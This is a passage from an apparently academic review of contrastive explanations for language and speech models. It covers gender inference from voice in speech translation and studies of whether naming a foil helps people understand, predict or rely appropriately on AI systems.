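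Other newer models have information about the speaker's voice, but the topic can outweigh it. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) had synthetic voices read first-person passages on stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral topics in English, Spanish and Mandarin. They asked five models from 2024 and 2025 to identify the speaker's gender. OpenAI's GPT-4o-audio was wrong 2% of the time when the topic's stereotype matched the voice and 90% when they conflicted.

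Liu and colleagues conclude that every model decided by the content rather than the voice. This is too strong, since one of the models, Kimi-Audio, made no errors in English or Spanish on passages where content and voice conflicted, though it got 55% wrong in Mandarin. Naming a speaker's gender is also a different task from inflecting a verb. Even so, a contrastive map for a model that decides by content might highlight the words that indicate the topic instead of "I".

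### Voice, identity and neutral forms

If a model defaults to masculine forms regardless of the speaker's voice, it misgenders most women. Using the voice reduces these errors but risks misgendering people whose voices don't fit the patterns the model has learned. Fucci and colleagues mention transgender people, children and people with vocal impairments. A higher score on the MuST-SHE benchmark doesn't show that a model works well for these speakers, because an average can hide errors that affect a small group. The benchmark's labels do avoid assuming that voice determines gender, since they come from how speakers identify themselves in their public profiles.

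Conti and colleagues say they do not recommend inferring gender from voice. They argue that this risks treating gender as a biological fact that a machine can detect, and that people need to understand what models do to control it. One alternative is to let speakers state their preference. Bentivogli and colleagues gave one of their cascades a tag with the speaker's gender, which raised the share of correct Italian forms for feminine words about the speaker from 16% to 43%. *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation* (2023) instead controls gender during translation, using separate language models trained on sentences in which speakers use one gender or the other.

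The contrast also limits what the maps can explain. With "diventata" as the target and "diventato" as the foil, the probability of a neutral wording could change without affecting the map. *The Unheard Alternative* acknowledges that a masculine–feminine contrast leaves out people who are neither men nor women, and that no speech translation dataset yet includes the newer forms some of them use.

Some translations are gender-neutral without using new word forms. Fucci and colleagues describe a case in which SeamlessM4T translated "to make sure" as "assicurarmi", which is the same for every speaker, while the reference had the masculine "essere sicuro". Conti and colleagues' analysis excludes such translations because they contain neither of the annotated forms. Using a neutral wording as the foil, to ask why a model wrote "essere sicuro" rather than "assicurarmi", would produce a map that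 no longer isolates the evidence about gender, because the two phrases also differ in structure and number of words.

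## Whether contrastive explanations suit people better

A map for "diventata" rather than "diventato" is useful only if people can understand it, and supporters of contrastive explanations expect the foil to help with this. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People explain things to each other contrastively.
2. People find explanations easier to use when these take the form they use themselves.
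3. Explanations of models should therefore be contrastive.

The argument that contrastive explanations suit people better comes mainly from Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, for which he examined more than 250 social science publications. He concludes that people ask only for contrastive explanations and that complete explanations would be too much to take in. He argues that laypeople should find contrastive explanations of AI systems more intuitive and more valuable because people seem "cognitively wired" to process contrasts.

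"Easier to use" can mean that an explanation helps people predict what a model will do, helps them make good decisions, or only makes them feel helped. Researchers have measured all three, and the results differ.

### How people explain things to each other

Miller cites experiments as well as philosophy to support the claim that people explain contrastively. In one by Chin-Parker and Cantelon, some participants described robots and others explained why each robot belonged to its category. The participants who explained mentioned fewer features than those who described, and concentrated on features that set one category apart from another.

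People are selective about causes too. The explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 required both faulty seals and oxygen in the air, but the seals are the better explanation. Oxygen is present at every launch, so it doesn't distinguish this launch from the successful ones. Miller takes the example from the psychologists Hilton and Slugoski, who held that people cite whatever was abnormal, and he lists later experiments that support this view.

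These findings show that people often choose causes that mark a difference, but they don't show that every explanation has a foil. Miller also cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who think people ask some why-questions out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world. On their view, the answer to such a question is an unbroken chain of causes.

The claim that people find contrastive explanations easier to use has less support. An experiment on the explanations people give doesn't show which kind they use best when they receive one. Explaining can even interfere with learning. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, which Miller describes, people who explained a set of categories while studying them learned the general pattern better than people who only thought aloud, but did worse on the exceptions.

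A saliency map also differs from the explanations in these experiments. Miller warns that showing someone the causes of a decision isn't the same as explaining it, because most people can't interpret a chain of causes. The map for "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog", but the reader has to work out why that word matters.

### Comparing people's explanations with models' explanations

If people explain contrastively, the words they point to should match a contrastive map better than a plain one. Eberle and colleagues tested this with the 100 biographies that crowd workers had marked. For each biography, they kept the words that at least two of its three workers had chosen and compared these with the words that scored highest in maps from RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5.

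Naming an alternative occupation halved the number of words people marked but had little effect on how well those words matched the maps. The researchers measured this match with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Across all occupations, the kappa scores for contrastive and plain maps differed by at most 0.06.

How much people agreed with each other depended more on the occupation than on which version of the question they answered. They agreed most about dentists, whose biographies always contained words like "dental", and least about physicians, whose biographies often had no such keyword. People who answered different versions agreed about as well as people who answered the same one. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain contrastively.

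One reply is that marking words may not show how people explain. The workers already knew the occupation and could only mark words, not give reasons.

The workers may also have had a foil in mind when the question didn't name one. Someone who reads "Why is this person described as a dentist?" may think of other medical jobs and mark words that rule them out. Both groups would then have been answering contrastive questions, so their choices should overlap. The longer answers to the plain question suggest that any unstated foil was broader than the one the researchers named.

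The comparison with the maps also did not measure the main effect of naming a foil, which was to shorten the answer. If people had marked four words, the researchers took the four highest-scoring words from each kind of map. The test could therefore show whether a map ranked the right words first, but not whether naming a foil made the map more selective.

Finally, contrastive and plain maps that are nearly the same will agree with people about equally well. In the two-class sentiment tasks they were almost identical, and on the biographies RoBERTa's two kinds of map had rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93. But this similarity doesn't explain the whole result. For the medium-sized T5 model the correlation was only 0.48, and the contrastive maps still didn't clearly agree better with the words people chose.

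### Predicting the model's choice

Yin and Neubig tested whether explanations help people predict what GPT-2 will write. Ten graduate students in machine learning read the beginnings of sentences and chose which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. Half of the 20 word pairs tested grammar, such as "herself" and "himself". The other pairs were words that GPT-2 tended to confuse, such as "wine" and "grape".

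Each student judged 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, which gave 4,000 judgments. For each pair, the student saw either no explanation or one of four kinds of map, chosen at random. The researchers balanced the sentences so that GPT-2 had preferred the correct word in half of them. A student who always chose the correct word would have scored 50%.

| Explanation | Correct predictions | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
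|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient times input, plain | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, plain | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Adding a foil raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points with either method. Yin and Neubig call the gain significant. Its *p*-value was 0.050, at the usual threshold, in a statistical model that allows for differences between students and between word pairs.

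In practice the gain is very small. If the students made 800 judgments with each kind of explanation, as the percentages suggest, the foil led to 13 more correct predictions with gradient times input and 12 more with erasure. The evidence for this gain is also fragile, because its significance depends on how the statistical model adjusts for students and word pairs. If we combine the two methods and treat all the judgments as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points, which is larger than the difference.

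The results are weakest for GPT-2's mistakes, which are what someone debugging a model most needs to understand. Even with contrastive maps, students predicted only 52% of these choices correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. In the table, accuracy on these mistakes is higher with the foil, by 2.5 points for one method and 5 for the other. But the effect is not significant in the statistical model (*p* = 0.460), where the estimate is a small loss, so the apparent gain may come from which students and word pairs happened to get which maps.

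The test also made predicting the model easier than it usually is. Students saw a map of the choice they had to predict, and the researchers had made that map knowing the answer. A student who saw a woman's name highlighted as evidence for the chosen word could infer that the word was "herself". The design makes sense for Yin and Neubig's question, which was whether a map was enough to understand a single example. Testing whether students had learned how GPT-2 works would require asking them about new sentences without the maps.

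### Making better decisions

Buçinca and colleagues did test people without help, but on their knowledge of exercise rather than of the model. In one task, participants choose an exercise for Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The system suggests Pilates. The ordinary explanation lists everything that makes Pilates suitable, including its intensity and its indoor, group setting. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but Pilates does more for flexibility.

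Participants completed five tasks alone, 14 with the system's advice, and then five more alone. The table gives averages adjusted for how well people did on the first five tasks. "Wrong advice followed" is how often they accepted the system's suggestion when it was wrong.

| Explanation | Correct with advice | Wrong advice followed | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice or explanation | 31% | | 32% |
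| Ordinary | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrastive, with a predicted mistake as the foil | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Contrastive, with the person's own answer as the foil | 57% | 59% | 43% |

Explanations with a foil based on a predicted mistake raised later scores by eight percentage points over ordinary explanations, or 0.4 of a question per person on a five-question test. The difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The researchers tested people straight afterwards, so they don't know how long the benefit lasts. The benefit also varied between people. Among those who saw these explanations, people who scored high on a measure of open-minded thinking got 52% right afterwards, compared with 42% for the rest.

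This is the best evidence here that a contrast can help people, but it comes from written explanations rather than saliency maps. GPT-4 wrote the explanations and added facts about exercise that people could learn and reuse. A saliency map for "barking" rather than "crying" contains no such facts.

The contrast didn't improve people's decisions while they still had the system's advice, and it didn't help them reject bad advice. Explanations in general can make people less likely to reject it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, in which people who saw explanations were more likely to accept an AI's decisions even when they were wrong.

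Buçinca and colleagues thought that seeing two options might make people more critical. It didn't, and they suggest this is because the foil was an even worse choice whenever the system was wrong, so people picked the better of two bad options. People who first gave their own answer followed wrong advice just as often. The researchers think an explanation of why someone's own answer is inferior may be especially persuasive, which is harmful when the advice is bad.

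Contrasts that present evidence *for* the alternative seem better at keeping people from following bad advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which such evidence reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations. Buçinca and colleagues cite a similar result for fact-checking, where people relied less on a language model's wrong answers if they saw reasons a claim might be true as well as reasons it might be false. A contrastive map with positive and negative scores also contains evidence for both outputs, so it could reduce over-reliance too if readers pay attention to the words that favor the foil.

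The benefit can also depend on the decision. Winikoff cites a study of self-driving cars by Omeiza and colleagues, in which contrastive explanations didn't significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary ones, but did help people judge who was accountable for a collision or near miss. That judgment involves comparing what a car did with what it should have done, which may be why explanations with a foil helped.

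### Feeling helped

In Yin and Neubig's experiment, adding a foil to the erasure maps raised the share that students rated useful from 47% to 65%, but raised their accuracy in predicting GPT-2's output by only 1.5 points. With contrastive erasure, students were right 71% of the time when they found the map useful and 54% when they didn't, so their ratings weren't arbitrary. Even so, asking students only for their opinions would have greatly exaggerated the benefit.

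Buçinca and colleagues found no correlation between how much people learned and how competent they felt. People who felt more connected to the AI, which included trusting it, tended to follow more of its wrong advice (correlation 0.22). In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had already warned against judging explanations by what people think of them.

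People do not always prefer contrastive explanations. Winikoff showed 104 participants six decisions by a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Participants preferred the contrastive explanation for two decisions and the full explanation for two others, with no significant preference for the other two. Separate groups that each saw only one kind of explanation rated the two kinds about equal in quality.

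On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and for the drone it was 3.67 and 3.17. With no explanation, the medians were 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, which didn't differ significantly from those of either other group. Contrastive explanations may therefore have avoided a loss of trust from long explanations without increasing trust. Both systems behaved sensibly in every scenario, so the experiment doesn't show whether contrastive explanations would also make people trust a faulty system more.

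A larger study, *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found similar preferences. Each of its 698 participants read about one automated decision and ranked six explanations of it. A complete list of causes came first overall, including for how understandable and trustworthy it was. Contrastive explanations did as well only in some situations. When an app predicted a late arrival, people liked a comparison with their usual journey about as much as the complete list. When a bank refused a loan, the favorites were a comparison with a successful applicant and a statement of what would have led to approval.

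Whether a foil leaves people less to take in also depends on what the contrastive explanation is compared with. It may be shorter than a complete explanation, but it still takes more effort than having none. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system said that comparing its proposed maneuver with alternatives helped them understand its reasoning. They also reported a higher workload, probably because the explanations gave them more to process.

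Research on counterfactual inputs has found the same gap between reported and measured understanding. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes that people consistently say these explanations help them understand a model, but several studies that measured understanding found no improvement. In the paper's own experiment, explanations that gave a single changed value had no significant effect on understanding, but those that gave a range of values did. How much of a model's behavior an explanation covers may therefore matter as much as whether it names an alternative.

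People may also like an explanation because it agrees with what they already believe. In the study by Ahn and colleagues, 135 participants justified their rankings by naming a feature they considered important or irrelevant. One person who read about the loan wrote that "income matters". An explanation that cited income would have satisfied this reader even if the bank's model had relied mainly on something else. Miller notes that a system designed to win trust might do better with a convincing explanation than with the most likely one.
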